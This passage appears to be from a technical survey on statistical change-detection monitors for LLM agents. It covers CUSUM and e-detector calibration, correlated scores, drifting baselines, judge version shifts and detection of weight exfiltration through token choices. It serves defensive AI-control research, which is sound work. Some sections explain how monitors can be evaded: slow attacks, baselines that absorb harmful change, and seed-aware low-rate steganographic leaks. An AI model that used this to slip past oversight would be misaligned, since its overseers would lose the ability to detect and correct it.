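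Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, uses CUSUM to monitor simulated systems of learning agents. Under his framework, designers first search for settings under simulated worst cases, such as 50% message loss, and then run the monitor beside the live system for 48 hours before it takes effect. Such a trial takes little effort and would have shown within an hour that the threshold of 4 in the fleet example was unsuitable.

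After launch, Alqithami's threshold adjusts automatically. It rises after each alarm and falls slightly after each step without an alarm, so that the alarm rate settles at a chosen target. This helps the monitor adapt to slow changes in normal work, but the rule counts real alarms as well as false ones, so a long attack would raise the threshold and make the monitor less sensitive to that attack. An operator who wants automatic adjustment should raise the threshold only after alarms that a reviewer has judged false.

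### A single calibrated threshold against E-valuator

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested how well a simple monitor can perform with calibration alone. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the judge's estimate of safety falls below a fixed threshold, without accumulating evidence from earlier scores. They set the threshold on held-out runs with known outcomes, once with the average guarantee and once with the high-confidence one, and compared both versions with E-valuator, which estimates a likelihood ratio from the whole history of scores.

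The first test was to flag wrong step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH dataset early. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The simple monitor and E-valuator with a calibrated threshold both kept false alarms within the limit, while E-valuator with the 1/α threshold exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. E-valuator flagged more wrong solutions, but the simple monitor raised its alarms sooner, about halfway through a solution.

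The averages leave out missed failures, as Itkin's delays do, so a monitor that catches fewer failures may seem faster because it catches mainly the obvious ones, which show up early. This objection does not apply to FineHarm, a set of harmful and harmless replies, because the simple monitor caught more failures there and raised its alarms earlier. On a third set, in which people tried to provoke harmful replies over several turns, E-valuator caught more failures, but the simple monitor was again faster.

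The judges read everything up to the current step, so their latest score already reflects the evidence behind the earlier ones. The results would probably be different with a judge that sees only one action at a time, so they don't show that accumulating evidence is useless.

The quality of the judge mattered more than the choice of monitor. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies on FineHarm, where the judge was trained for that task, but fewer than 80% on the multi-turn conversations, where the judge was the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the judge on MATH with the probability that Mistral itself gave to its least likely token in each step, which takes no extra computation. The share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50% with a false-alarm limit of about 30%.

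The same method can limit missed attacks instead of false alarms if the operator calibrates the threshold on harmful runs. The false-alarm rate then depends on how well the judge distinguishes harmful runs from harmless ones, and the limit on missed attacks is guaranteed only for attacks that resemble the calibration runs.

### When calibration does not carry over

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on agents and found much less reassuring calibration results. Each threshold was set to keep false alarms within a limit of 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence. If the calibration data could not support a limit, the monitor raised no alarms.

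The main experiment used AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, with an agent running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. After the agent read a planted instruction, the probe predicted whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. Gao ran each case ten times and counted it as a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggered the alarm. Counted this way, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes about 40% over ten independent attempts. An operator whose agents automatically retry failed tasks will also see more false alarms per task.

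One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but it detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting. It ranked most attacks above most normal attempts, but the few normal attempts with even higher scores determine a strict threshold.

At the 10% setting, Gao's main probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the 100 calibration cases, a result that bad would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The two sets used the same benchmark, model and type of attack, and differed only in the users' tasks. A limit on the average false-alarm rate can also leave one team with most of the interruptions. At the 5% setting, a monitor that read only the visible text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks in the messaging app Slack.

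In a second agent test, on tasks in a web-based customer database, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874. But Gao had only 23 independent normal task types for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms at all, which is why its false-alarm rate was zero.

Two other tests had better results. With false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, monitors that combined activations and text caught 64% and 74% of high-stakes prompts in the first test, and 72% and 78% of the requests that a model would refuse in the second. The calibration set in the first test had only 69 normal cases, so the 5% threshold had to be set at the highest score among them. The actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, so the small sample would have caused the operator to miss more high-stakes prompts.

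The AgentDojo test shows that calibration on one set of tasks may not hold on the next. It used one small model and only 38 of the 40 attack cases that Gao had planned, so it does not show that activation probes fail in general. Abbasi and colleagues found larger failures when they simulated a move to unfamiliar tools. Hiding every tool name from the recurrent network raised its false-alarm rate from 4.5% to 74%. Training the network with some tool names hidden at random kept the rate at about 5% to 7%. Results also varied with the data for AlignmentCheck, which they did not train. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless AgentDojo runs and 31% of normal AgentDrift sessions. Operators therefore need to calibrate on their own agents' work and recalibrate when the tools or tasks change.

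### What happens after an alarm

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the alarm triggers. Schirmer and colleagues list three responses: stopping the output, using a stronger judge and calling in a person. For an agent with tools, a useful intermediate step is to restrict what it can do. For example, it can keep reading files but cannot send messages or spend money until someone has checked the record. Pausing the agent is safer, but can itself do harm if the agent is halfway through changing a database.

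The threshold can be low when the response takes few resources and causes little disruption. In the fleet example, a first level at h = 4 would send 1,480 sessions a day to a stronger judge, one for every 338 actions. If that judge wrongly confirmed 1% of them, people would have to review about 15 sessions a day. A second level at h = 11.3 could pause the agent without waiting for the judge, and would cause about one unnecessary pause a day. An attack that raised the scores by one standard deviation would reach the first level after about 8 actions and the second after about 23.

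Alqithami's framework escalates in a similar way. It first reduces the rewards of the agents it identifies as responsible, then adds a filter that blocks forbidden actions. For suspected collusion, it weakens the links between agents. After three separate alerts within 300 seconds, it freezes the agents' learning and notifies a human operator. In his simulations, the median detection delay under attack was 71 steps, and the middle half of delays ranged from 39 to 177 steps, so the first response often came late.

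The operator must also decide what happens to the statistic after an alarm. If it stays above the threshold, every further action triggers another alarm. Resetting it to zero avoids this, and the fleet calculation assumes this reset. If the attack continues after the reset, a CUSUM with h = 4 raises its next alarm about eight actions later. Restarting with the head start of h/2 instead of at zero makes that alarm come sooner.

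Resets can undermine a two-level design. If the sum returns to zero each time it reaches 4 and the stronger judge clears the session, it will almost never reach 11.3. An attack that the judge fails to recognise could then continue indefinitely. The operator can prevent this by keeping two sums of the same scores. When the judge clears a session, only the lower-level sum resets, and the sum that can pause the agent keeps accumulating until a person has reviewed the session.

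## What happens when scores are dependent or their distribution is unknown?

The run lengths and delays calculated so far mostly rest on three textbook assumptions: each score is independent of the earlier ones, the operator knows the baseline distribution, and the operator knows what kind of change to expect. Agent scores violate all three. Correlation between successive scores is the most serious violation, because at a high threshold it can multiply false alarms a thousandfold.

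### How agent scores differ from the textbook

The steps of one run share a context, so one suspicious-looking file can raise many scores in a row. The agent also chooses each action in response to earlier results. Xie argues that this makes it hard to justify even exchangeability, the weaker assumption that the scores are equally likely in any order. He suggests looking for a change in the distribution of each score given the past.

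The scores are also not normally distributed. They lie between 0 and 1, and most scores for ordinary behavior are near 0, with a tail to the right. If they follow a beta distribution, a common model for such numbers, with the running example's mean of 0.10 and standard deviation of 0.05, about 0.9% of them exceed the Shewhart limit of 0.25. This gives a false alarm every 114 scores on average, instead of the 741 expected under a normal distribution. The same skew would cut the ARL0 of a CUSUM with h = 11.3 to roughly a tenth of its nominal value. Qiu and Li note in *Distribution-Free Monitoring of Univariate Processes* that charts designed for normal data are unreliable on other data.

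Typical scores also differ between types of task, so a score that is ordinary in a security review may be alarming in a spelling correction. An attack may not raise every score. For example, an agent that sends out one password may produce two or three high scores and leave its average almost unchanged.

### What correlation does to false alarms

The simplest model of dependence is a first-order autoregression, in which each standardised score keeps a share φ of the previous one and adds fresh noise:

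zₜ = φzₜ₋₁ + εₜ

With φ = 0.5, neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, scores two steps apart 0.25, and so on. High scores therefore come in groups, and a CUSUM adds them up. The relevant quantity is the long-run variance, which is the variance of a long sum divided by the number of scores in it:

v = 1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3

A diffusion approximation replaces the CUSUM's jumps with continuous random motion that has the same drift and long-run variance. With a correction for overshoot, it gives

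ARL0 ≈ v/(2k²) × (eˣ − x − 1), where x = 2k(h + 1.166√v)/v

This is Siegmund's formula when v = 1. The table compares the two cases for k = 0.5 and the fleet that produces 500,000 scores a day.

| Threshold h | ARL0, independent scores | ARL0, correlation 0.5 (approximate) | False alarms per day, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 27 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 938 | 42 | 12,000 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 143 | 3,500 |
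| 11.3 | 500,000 | 480 | 1,050 |

The approximation is rough at low thresholds, which the sum can cross in a few steps, so the 27 in the first row is better read as "a few tens". The effect of dependence grows with the threshold because x rises only a third as fast as for independent scores. The fleet would need a threshold of about 32 to return to one false alarm a day. Detecting a rise of one standard deviation would then take about 62 actions instead of 23, which is longer than the 50-action sessions in that example.

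Checking only the correlation between neighbouring scores can mislead. Suppose half of the variance comes from a context that fades slowly, with φ = 0.9, and half from fresh errors by the judge. *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation* studies this kind of process, an autoregression observed with measurement error. Neighbouring scores have a correlation of only 0.45, but the long-run variance is 10 times the variance of a single score. The operator therefore has to estimate the correlations at all distances. Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart*, automate that estimate from training data and use it in a CUSUM that doesn't require normal scores.

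The EWMA chart has the same problem. With λ = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the average's standard deviation rises from 0.33 to 0.51, so it lies outside the limits of ±0.90 about 8% of the time instead of 0.7%. The operator would have to widen the limits to ±1.37 to restore the 0.7% rate. The chart's ability to detect shifts is less affected, and *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found it quite robust. The Shewhart chart's false alarms do not become more frequent, because each score is as likely as before to pass the limit, but they arrive in clusters.

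### Four remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to fit a model of normal sequences and monitor its prediction errors, the differences between each score and its forecast. In the autoregression, the error is zₜ − 0.5zₜ₋₁, and these errors are independent, so the ordinary thresholds again give the intended false-alarm rate. But after the first changed score, each forecast includes half of the rise, so later errors show only the other half. At an ARL0 of 338, a CUSUM on the errors would detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about 17 actions. A CUSUM on the raw scores with h raised to 10.3 would take about 19, and independent scores would need only 8.

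*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts an agent's next step. The monitor represents each step with an embedding of the output (a list of numbers that captures its meaning), the model's uncertainty about its tokens and data about the action. A recurrent network with fixed random weights takes these as input. Only its final linear layer is fitted to predict the next step, using healthy runs. The method needs no examples of failure and much less computation than a model call.

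The operator can also give one score to a whole task or a block of actions. Averaging ten actions at a time reduces the correlation between successive scores from 0.5 to about 0.08. However, the monitor can then raise an alarm only at the end of a block, and if the block is a whole task, the alarm may come too late to stop the harmful action.

Separate baselines address differences between task types. Suppose half of the tasks are routine edits with a mean score of 0.07 and half are security reviews with a mean of 0.13, both with a standard deviation of 0.04. The pooled scores have the running example's mean of 0.10 and standard deviation of 0.05. With that baseline, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 raises a false alarm after about 24 actions of a harmless security review. During a routine edit, it takes about 68 actions to detect an attack that raises every score by 0.05. With a baseline for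 each type, the same settings give one false alarm per 338 actions and detect the attack in about 6, if scores within a type are independent. The operator needs clean data for every type and a reliable way to classify tasks. An attacker who gets an edit classified as a security review gains a more lenient baseline.

The operator can also leave the chart unchanged and set its threshold by bootstrap, sampling blocks of consecutive scores. Short blocks lose much of the dependence. In the autoregression, the long-run variance is 3, but resampling single scores gives 1, blocks of five give 2.2, and blocks of twenty give 2.8. Longer blocks require more data, since a record of 1,000 actions contains only 50 separate blocks of twenty.

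*Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* also sets its limits by resampling, but it replaces the single CUSUM limit with a sequence of limits. The limit at any moment depends on how long ago the sum was last zero.

### A baseline estimated from few runs

All of these charts compare new scores with an estimated baseline. When the baseline mean is estimated from 50 independent normal scores, its standard error is 0.14 standard deviations. An estimate that is too low by that amount cuts the ARL0 of the k = 0.5, h = 4 chart from 338 to about 140, and about one baseline in six will be at least that much too low. An equal overestimate raises ARL0 to about 910, but real changes then take longer to detect. Correlation makes the estimate less precise. At φ = 0.5, 50 scores estimate the mean about as precisely as 17 independent ones.

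Longer monitoring does not correct the error in the estimate, because the new scores are not used to update it. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves this for a chart that judges each observation separately. The baseline sample determines the probability of a false alarm on each normal observation, and therefore the actual ARL0, which may differ from the intended one.

An operator has only one baseline sample, so a good average over all possible samples does not guarantee that their chart will perform well. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes a stricter criterion, under which all but a small share of possible baseline samples must give at least a chosen ARL0. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) meets such a criterion by resampling the baseline data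 to gauge the error in the estimates, then adjusting the chart to allow for that error.

In the running example, suppose the operator wants 90% confidence that ARL0 is at least 338. With 50 baseline scores, and ignoring error in the standard deviation, h must rise from 4 to about 5.6. This increases the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 8.3 actions to 11.5. More baseline scores would reduce this increase. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) simulated baselines of 25, 50 and 100 small groups of measurements and recommends at least 100 when the false-alarm target is strict. The operator could also re-estimate the baseline during deployment, but scores from an attack can then become part of it.

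### Ranks instead of scores

If the distribution of normal scores is unknown, the operator can replace each new score with its rank among a sample of n normal scores. When the new score comes from the same continuous distribution as the sample, its rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1, whatever the distribution's shape. The false-alarm rate of a CUSUM or EWMA on the ranks therefore does not depend on that shape.

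Chakraborti's *Distribution-Free Exceedance CUSUM Control Charts for Location* uses a simpler statistic based on how often observations exceed a chosen value from the reference sample. This statistic can be more efficient than ranks when the data are heavy-tailed or right-skewed, as risk scores often are.

Ranks discard the size of extreme scores. If the first eight scores of the invented stream are the reference sample, five of the eight changed scores rank above all of them. The score of 0.205 at action 15 then counts the same as 0.160 at action 16, and so would a score of 0.95. A rank-based chart should therefore run alongside a fixed limit on the raw score. Ties are also a problem because many language-model judges return only a few distinct grades. Breaking ties at random keeps the false-alarm rate correct but adds noise. Ranking also doesn't remove dependence, since a group of high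 scores becomes a group of high ranks.

### E-detectors

An e-detector can work without assuming that scores are normal or independent. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) builds one by starting a new e-process at every observation, much as CUSUM starts a new SPRT, and adding up their current values. While nothing has changed, each e-process has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected sum at the time of the alarm is at most the expected number of observations up to then. The sum must reach 1/α to raise the alarm, so ARL0 is at least 1/α.

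For scores between 0 and 1, the baseline hypothesis can be as broad as "given everything so far, the next score averages at most 0.10". A suitable e-process multiplies its value by 1 + 5(x − 0.10) after each score x. This factor averages at most 1 under the baseline, and no score can do worse than halve the evidence. The sum of all the e-processes, R, follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × (1 + 5(xₜ − 0.10))

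On the sixteen scores, R is 6.7 at action 8 and 85 at action 16, well below a threshold of 338. The version with exact likelihood ratios reached 488 by action 15. If the scores stayed at their new level, the e-detector would raise an alarm around action 23, a delay of about 15 actions instead of 7. Using 10 instead of 5 would bring R to 304 by action 16, but then a single score of zero would erase all the evidence.

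The guarantee does not require independence, but the autoregression still violates the baseline hypothesis. After a score of 0.20, its next score averages 0.15, which is above the limit of 0.10. The operator has to make the limit depend on the history or set it at the highest average that normal work can produce after any history, but a high limit prevents the method from detecting small attacks.

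*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) takes the second route. Its model gives a range of acceptable probabilities for the next observation after each history, and the monitor bets against the whole range. In one example, a simulated agent's move to the right should succeed with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that multiplies the evidence by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair, because the expected multiplier within that range is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If wind raises the true probability to 0.95, the evidence grows by about 4.5% per move, so a monitor with a 1% limit on false alarms would take roughly 100 moves to raise an alarm. The method allows any dependence on the past, but the false-alarm limit no longer holds if the probabilities under normal behaviour fall outside the model's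 range.

### When neither distribution is known

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a method that does not require the operator to specify normal behaviour in advance. The operator chooses only a broad family of distributions, such as all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. For each distribution in the family, the method starts an e-process at every observation to test whether the scores came from that distribution, then adds these e-processes together. It takes the smallest of the resulting sums, so an alarm means that no single distribution in the family explains the stream well.

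With a threshold of A, ARL0 is at least A, and the chance of a false alarm within m observations is at most m/A. The main theorems assume that scores are independent and share one distribution until the change. Saha and Ramdas extend the method to a two-state Markov chain, in which each observation depends on the previous one, but the operator still has to specify that form of dependence.

In simulations using normal data with known variance, the mean rose after 500 observations, and the threshold was 1,000. For a rise of one standard deviation, the e-detector's average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method based on repeated confidence intervals. By Siegmund's approximation, a CUSUM set up with the distributions before and after the change would need about 10.5 observations to detect the same rise at an ARL0 of 1,000. For a rise of two standard deviations,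 the e-detector's average delay was 5.2 observations.

The penalty can be larger for other data. In a test on yes-or-no observations, the rate rose from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations. With a threshold of 100,000, the median detection delay was 314 observations, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 132, although the test used a simplified and more conservative statistic.

A different weighting of the starting times limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For a rise of one standard deviation after 500 observations, the main term of this delay alone is about 12 observations. If the change comes after only three normal scores, no detector with a 1% lifetime false-alarm limit has more than a 48% chance of ever noticing it, because the changed scores could equally be the baseline. An agent compromised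 from its first action produces no normal scores for comparison, so the operator needs normal data from earlier runs.

### A monitor for stolen model weights

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) applies an e-process to a security problem in which normal behaviour is noisy and the attacker is patient. A compromised server can leak a model's weights by hiding bits in its choice of tokens, since several are often plausible. The defender replays each prompt on a trusted server with the same random seed to determine which tokens should have been chosen. A different token counts as a mismatch, but small numerical differences between machines also cause mismatches. Between 41% and 87% of normal responses contained at least one, depending on the model.

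Harmless mismatches occur mostly where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. The monitor therefore records, for each of seven levels, whether a response contains a mismatch where the margin between those tokens was above that level. Each response gives one yes-or-no observation per level, so dependence between tokens within a response does not matter.

Calibration takes place in a period when the server is known to be clean. For each model, 125 normal responses set the seven levels and another 125 show how often normal responses trigger each one. To allow for the small sample, the monitor uses a cautious upper bound q on each rate. Even an event that never occurred in the 125 responses gets a bound of about 5.6%, so an attack that triggers it less often than that is unlikely to build up evidence. After each response, the evidence at each level is multiplied by

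1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. The weight λ depends only on earlier responses, and is zero unless their estimated event rate exceeds q. With q = 10%, one event can multiply the evidence by up to 5.5, while a response without one can at worst halve it. The alarm sounds when the average over the seven levels reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, half of it reserved for the possibility that a calibrated bound is too low.

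The experiments covered attackers who did not know the seed and attackers who did. Those who knew it hid bits only in near-ties, with three settings that leaked progressively more. The table gives the share of attacks detected within 250 responses.

| Model | Seed unknown (median responses to alarm) | Seed known, low leak rate | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% (6) | 0% | 46% | 100% |
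| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% (10) | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% (9) | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% (14) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor raised no false alarms. A rule that alerted at the first highly suspicious token flagged at least 98% of normal streams and caught none of the attacks made without the seed. The two models on which attacks were hard to detect had more harmless mismatches at wide margins, which made the attacker's mismatches harder to distinguish. At the highest rate tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could leak about 2,100 bits in 250 responses. That is a negligible fraction of the model's weights but enough to leak eight 256-bit encryption keys.

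The 1,000 test streams for each setting were resampled from a single pool of 250 responses, so the false-alarm result is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials would give. Resampling also removes any dependence between successive responses. In addition, a change in prompts or hardware can invalidate the calibrated rates.

The attacks also began with the first response. If an attack began later, the long normal history would keep the estimated event rate low, and λ depends on that rate. Suppose 1,000 normal responses triggered an event 2% of the time, with a bound of 10%, and the attack then triggered it every time. λ would stay at zero for nearly 90 attacked responses. An e-detector would shorten that wait by starting a new e-process at each response. But if it weighted every start equally, it would guarantee only the average time to a false alarm, not a 1% limit on the probability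 of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime.

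## How can a monitor tell an attack from a change in normal work or in the judge?

An alarm shows that the distribution of scores has changed, but not why. The rise in the invented stream could come from a change in the agent, its tasks, its environment or the judge. The scores could look the same in all four cases, so the operator needs other evidence to identify the cause.

| What changed | Example | Where to look |
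|---|---|---|
| The agent | A hijack, a poisoned memory or a new model version | The run itself, and the agent's behaviour on fixed test tasks |
| Its tasks | Users move from spelling corrections to security reviews | The mix of task types |
| Its environment | A search tool returns different pages | Tool logs, and other agents that use the same tool |
| The judge | A provider updates the model behind it | New scores for old actions |

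The number of streams that change together is a clue to the cause. A hijack may affect a single agent, while a new judge version shifts the scores in every stream at once. The fleet of 1,000 agents with a CUSUM threshold of 11.3 should get about one false alarm a day, so twenty alarms in an hour suggest a shared cause. That cause can still be an attack, for example on a tool that all the agents use.

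*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests spotting changes in tasks by tracking how often each kind of request occurs and flagging spikes that have no operational explanation. Changes in the agent itself are harder to interpret. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists as an open question how monitors can tell legitimate changes in an agent's goals from adversarial ones without restricting useful autonomy.

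### Fixed and moving baselines

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents that are supposed to change because they learn from each other. Their monitor asks every agent the same questions at every step, so a change in users' requests cannot directly affect the result. It then reduces all the answers to one number per step:

- An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
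- The monitor measures how much the answers differ between agents and between steps. It then places each agent at each step as a point on a map, so that similar answers lie close together.
- It compares the whole group's points at each step with those at every other step, and compresses these differences into a single coordinate per step.

Steps where the group gave similar answers therefore get similar numbers. A Shewhart chart then monitors these numbers, with limits taken from a reference window.

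The simulation had five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, each with a searchable memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed over time. At every step, each agent asked another agent five questions and could store the replies. Agents that kept their old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, which is no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better, so in this system a change in an agent's answers often means that it is working properly.

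The fixed chart used limits calculated from steps 100 to 300 throughout. As the agents kept learning, the monitored number drifted below the old mean and the chart raised repeated false alarms. A larger baseline sample would not have helped, because the alarms came from a real change in behaviour, not from an error in estimating a stable mean. The other chart recalculated its limits at every step from the previous 200 steps, and the number mostly stayed within them.

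Helm and colleagues show this difference in a plot but give no false-alarm rates for it, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The experiment was also not a live test, because the method fitted the coordinates for all steps together, so each number depended partly on later answers.

### What a moving baseline forgets

A monitor with a moving baseline can stop detecting a lasting shift, as Helm and colleagues describe in a lemma. Suppose the scores are independent and, from some step onwards, every score is higher by the same amount. After w steps, a window of w scores contains only changed scores. The newest score and the window's mean have then risen equally, so the difference between them behaves as it did before the change. The window's standard deviation is also back to normal. The alarm rate therefore returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate, even though the shift is still present.

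In the running example, the mean score rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The mean of a 200-action window reaches 0.125 after 100 actions at the new level, so a typical new score is only half the original standard deviation above the window's mean. After 200 such actions, the window's mean is 0.15 and the new behaviour has become the baseline.

A CUSUM has the same weakness if it standardises each score against a moving window. It accumulates evidence while the window is filling, but afterwards its increments average −k again and the sum drains away. For a rise of one standard deviation and an allowance of 0.5, the average increment after j changed scores is roughly

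(1 − j/w) − 0.5

With a window of w scores, the CUSUM rises on average only for the first w/2 scores after the shift, gaining about w/8 over that period. A window of 200 gives a gain of 25, well above the fleet's threshold of 11.3. A window of 50 gives a gain of only about 6, so the CUSUM would usually miss the shift. The window should therefore be much longer than the detection delay.

A moving baseline can also absorb harmful change if the change is slow enough. Helm and colleagues prove this for charts with moving limits, and prove that a fixed chart raises false alarms after a large legitimate change. Their proof for moving limits assumes that normal values are independent and share one distribution, which they acknowledge is not true of their own simulation. It also assumes conditions on how an attack affects the monitored number, rather than deriving them from the behaviour of real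 agents. The lemma requires a pure shift in level. If the shape of the distribution also changes, the alarm rate may settle at a different value.

Helm and colleagues also conjecture that no monitoring procedure can accept all legitimate learning and still detect every adversary. The conjecture is unproved, but if an attack and a legitimate change produce exactly the same distribution of scores, no calculation on those scores can tell them apart. Tool calls, memory writes or human review might still distinguish them. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist for monitors that see more than an agent's answers, but they leave the question open.

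### Safeguards for the baseline

One safeguard is to keep a fixed reference alongside the one that is updated over time. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* calls the fixed one a "golden" reference distribution, built from training data or a curated validation set. Comparing new scores with the updated reference detects sudden changes, and comparing them with the fixed reference shows how far behaviour has moved since someone last approved it.

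The frozen chart is better used to trigger a review than to pause the agent, because letting it pause the agent would bring back the false alarms of a fixed baseline. In the running example, the operator could review the agent whenever the average of the last 200 scores exceeds 0.125. If the scores are independent, that average would almost never get so high by chance.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a rule that places an agent under review when its drift measure exceeds a threshold, and allows quarantine only when the measure exceeds 1.5 times that threshold. In a simulation, this rule separated every healthy agent from every agent with injected drift. But the healthy agents stayed within their validated range of behaviour, so the simulation provides little evidence about how the rule handles agents that change for good reasons.

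The operator can also stop the baseline from updating itself. New runs wait in a queue and enter the baseline only after a reviewer has checked a sample. If 1% of the queued runs are malicious, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, although the reviewer still has to recognise it. It also makes sense to read the highest-scoring runs. The baseline becomes outdated between reviews, so agents whose work changes quickly need more frequent reviews.

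When the operator installs a new model or tool, the change point is known, so the operator can reset the CUSUM and start a new baseline. But if that baseline uses only scores collected after launch, an attack during the first days becomes part of it. It is safer to run the new version on test tasks before launch and take a provisional baseline from those scores. A log of model and tool versions also helps explain later alarms, but a matching entry does not rule out an attack, because an attack can coincide with an update.

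### When the judge changes

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The last column of the table shows what share of the top 30% of proposals changed when the new version replaced the old one.

| Judge update | Change in mean score (standard deviations) | Top proposals that changed |
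|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly due to chance | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

These judges scored quality, but suppose a risk judge shifted by a similar amount. If the judge became stricter by 0.33 standard deviations, the fleet's CUSUM with a threshold of 11.3 would go from one false alarm a day to about 450 a day. If the judge became more lenient by the same amount, the average delay in detecting an attack that raises scores by one standard deviation would grow from 23 actions to about 56. Both estimates use Siegmund's approximation for independent normal scores.

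The new Mistral version failed differently, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though its written comments still varied. A CUSUM could miss this failure if the common score lay near the baseline mean, because the sum would stay at zero. The operator can detect it by tracking the share of scores equal to the most common value.

Zhang and Yang match the repair to the kind of failure. If the new judge shifts all scores but keeps their order, recalibration is enough, which for a CUSUM means adjusting the baseline. If the order changes, the old scores can't be converted into the new ones, so the operator has to rescore the old runs. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score should not be deployed.

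One proposal is to test a new judge on fixed items, with about 200 calls, before switching to it. The result depends on which items are used. Gemma's update looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a specially constructed set but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool. The Mistral update that failed on research proposals could still tell good code from bad in code reviews. An operator should therefore draw the test items from the kind of work the agent does.

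### Anchor items for unannounced changes

A provider may also update a judge without telling its users. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects such changes with anchor items, a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor, and the monitor records the gap between that score and the human one. A change in the monitored system cannot affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the average gap must come from the judge. The monitor compares each gap with the average gap from before monitoring began, so the judge does not have to agree with people at the outset.

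The monitor runs an e-process (a running measure of evidence) for each direction of change on each scoring criterion. With five criteria, it runs ten e-processes and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 10%.

A separate monitor watches the system's own scores for a fall in quality. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a chosen number of items after the system alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the anchor alarm has not occurred by the end of that window, the verdict is that the system changed.

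Li tested this on assistant replies and on summaries, using streams of 1,200 items with a change to the judge at item 300. The judge scored one of 200 anchors every five items. Li either replaced the judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria, or kept the original model and gave it a stricter prompt. The table compares three ways of monitoring the same anchor gaps. Each cell gives the figure for replies first, then the figure for summaries.

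| Method | False alarms with no change | Lenient judge detected | Strict judge detected | Median delay for strict judge (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor e-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% | 370, 205 |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% | 138, 72 |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% | 530, 248 |

The rolling z-test runs an ordinary 5% significance test on recent gaps each time a new gap arrives, so its false alarms accumulate. It raised an alarm in every stream with a changed judge, but 16 of the 60 alarms for replies and 10 of the 60 for summaries came before the change. Those early alarms are the only reason its detection rates are below 100%.

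Li set the threshold of the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, on 60 streams without a change. For replies, the test detected the lenient judge no more often than it raised false alarms. But its sensitivity depends on its allowance, so this result does not rule out a CUSUM designed for small shifts. The e-process had the best combination of results, but it was slow, with a delay of 370 items, during which the judge rescored 74 anchors.

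The monitor can identify the cause correctly only if the anchors trigger an alarm soon enough. The strict judge lowered the system's scores, which could also trigger the system alarm. With a waiting period of 50 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 runs for replies and 5 of 120 for summaries. Waiting up to 300 items reduced these errors to 10 and 0.

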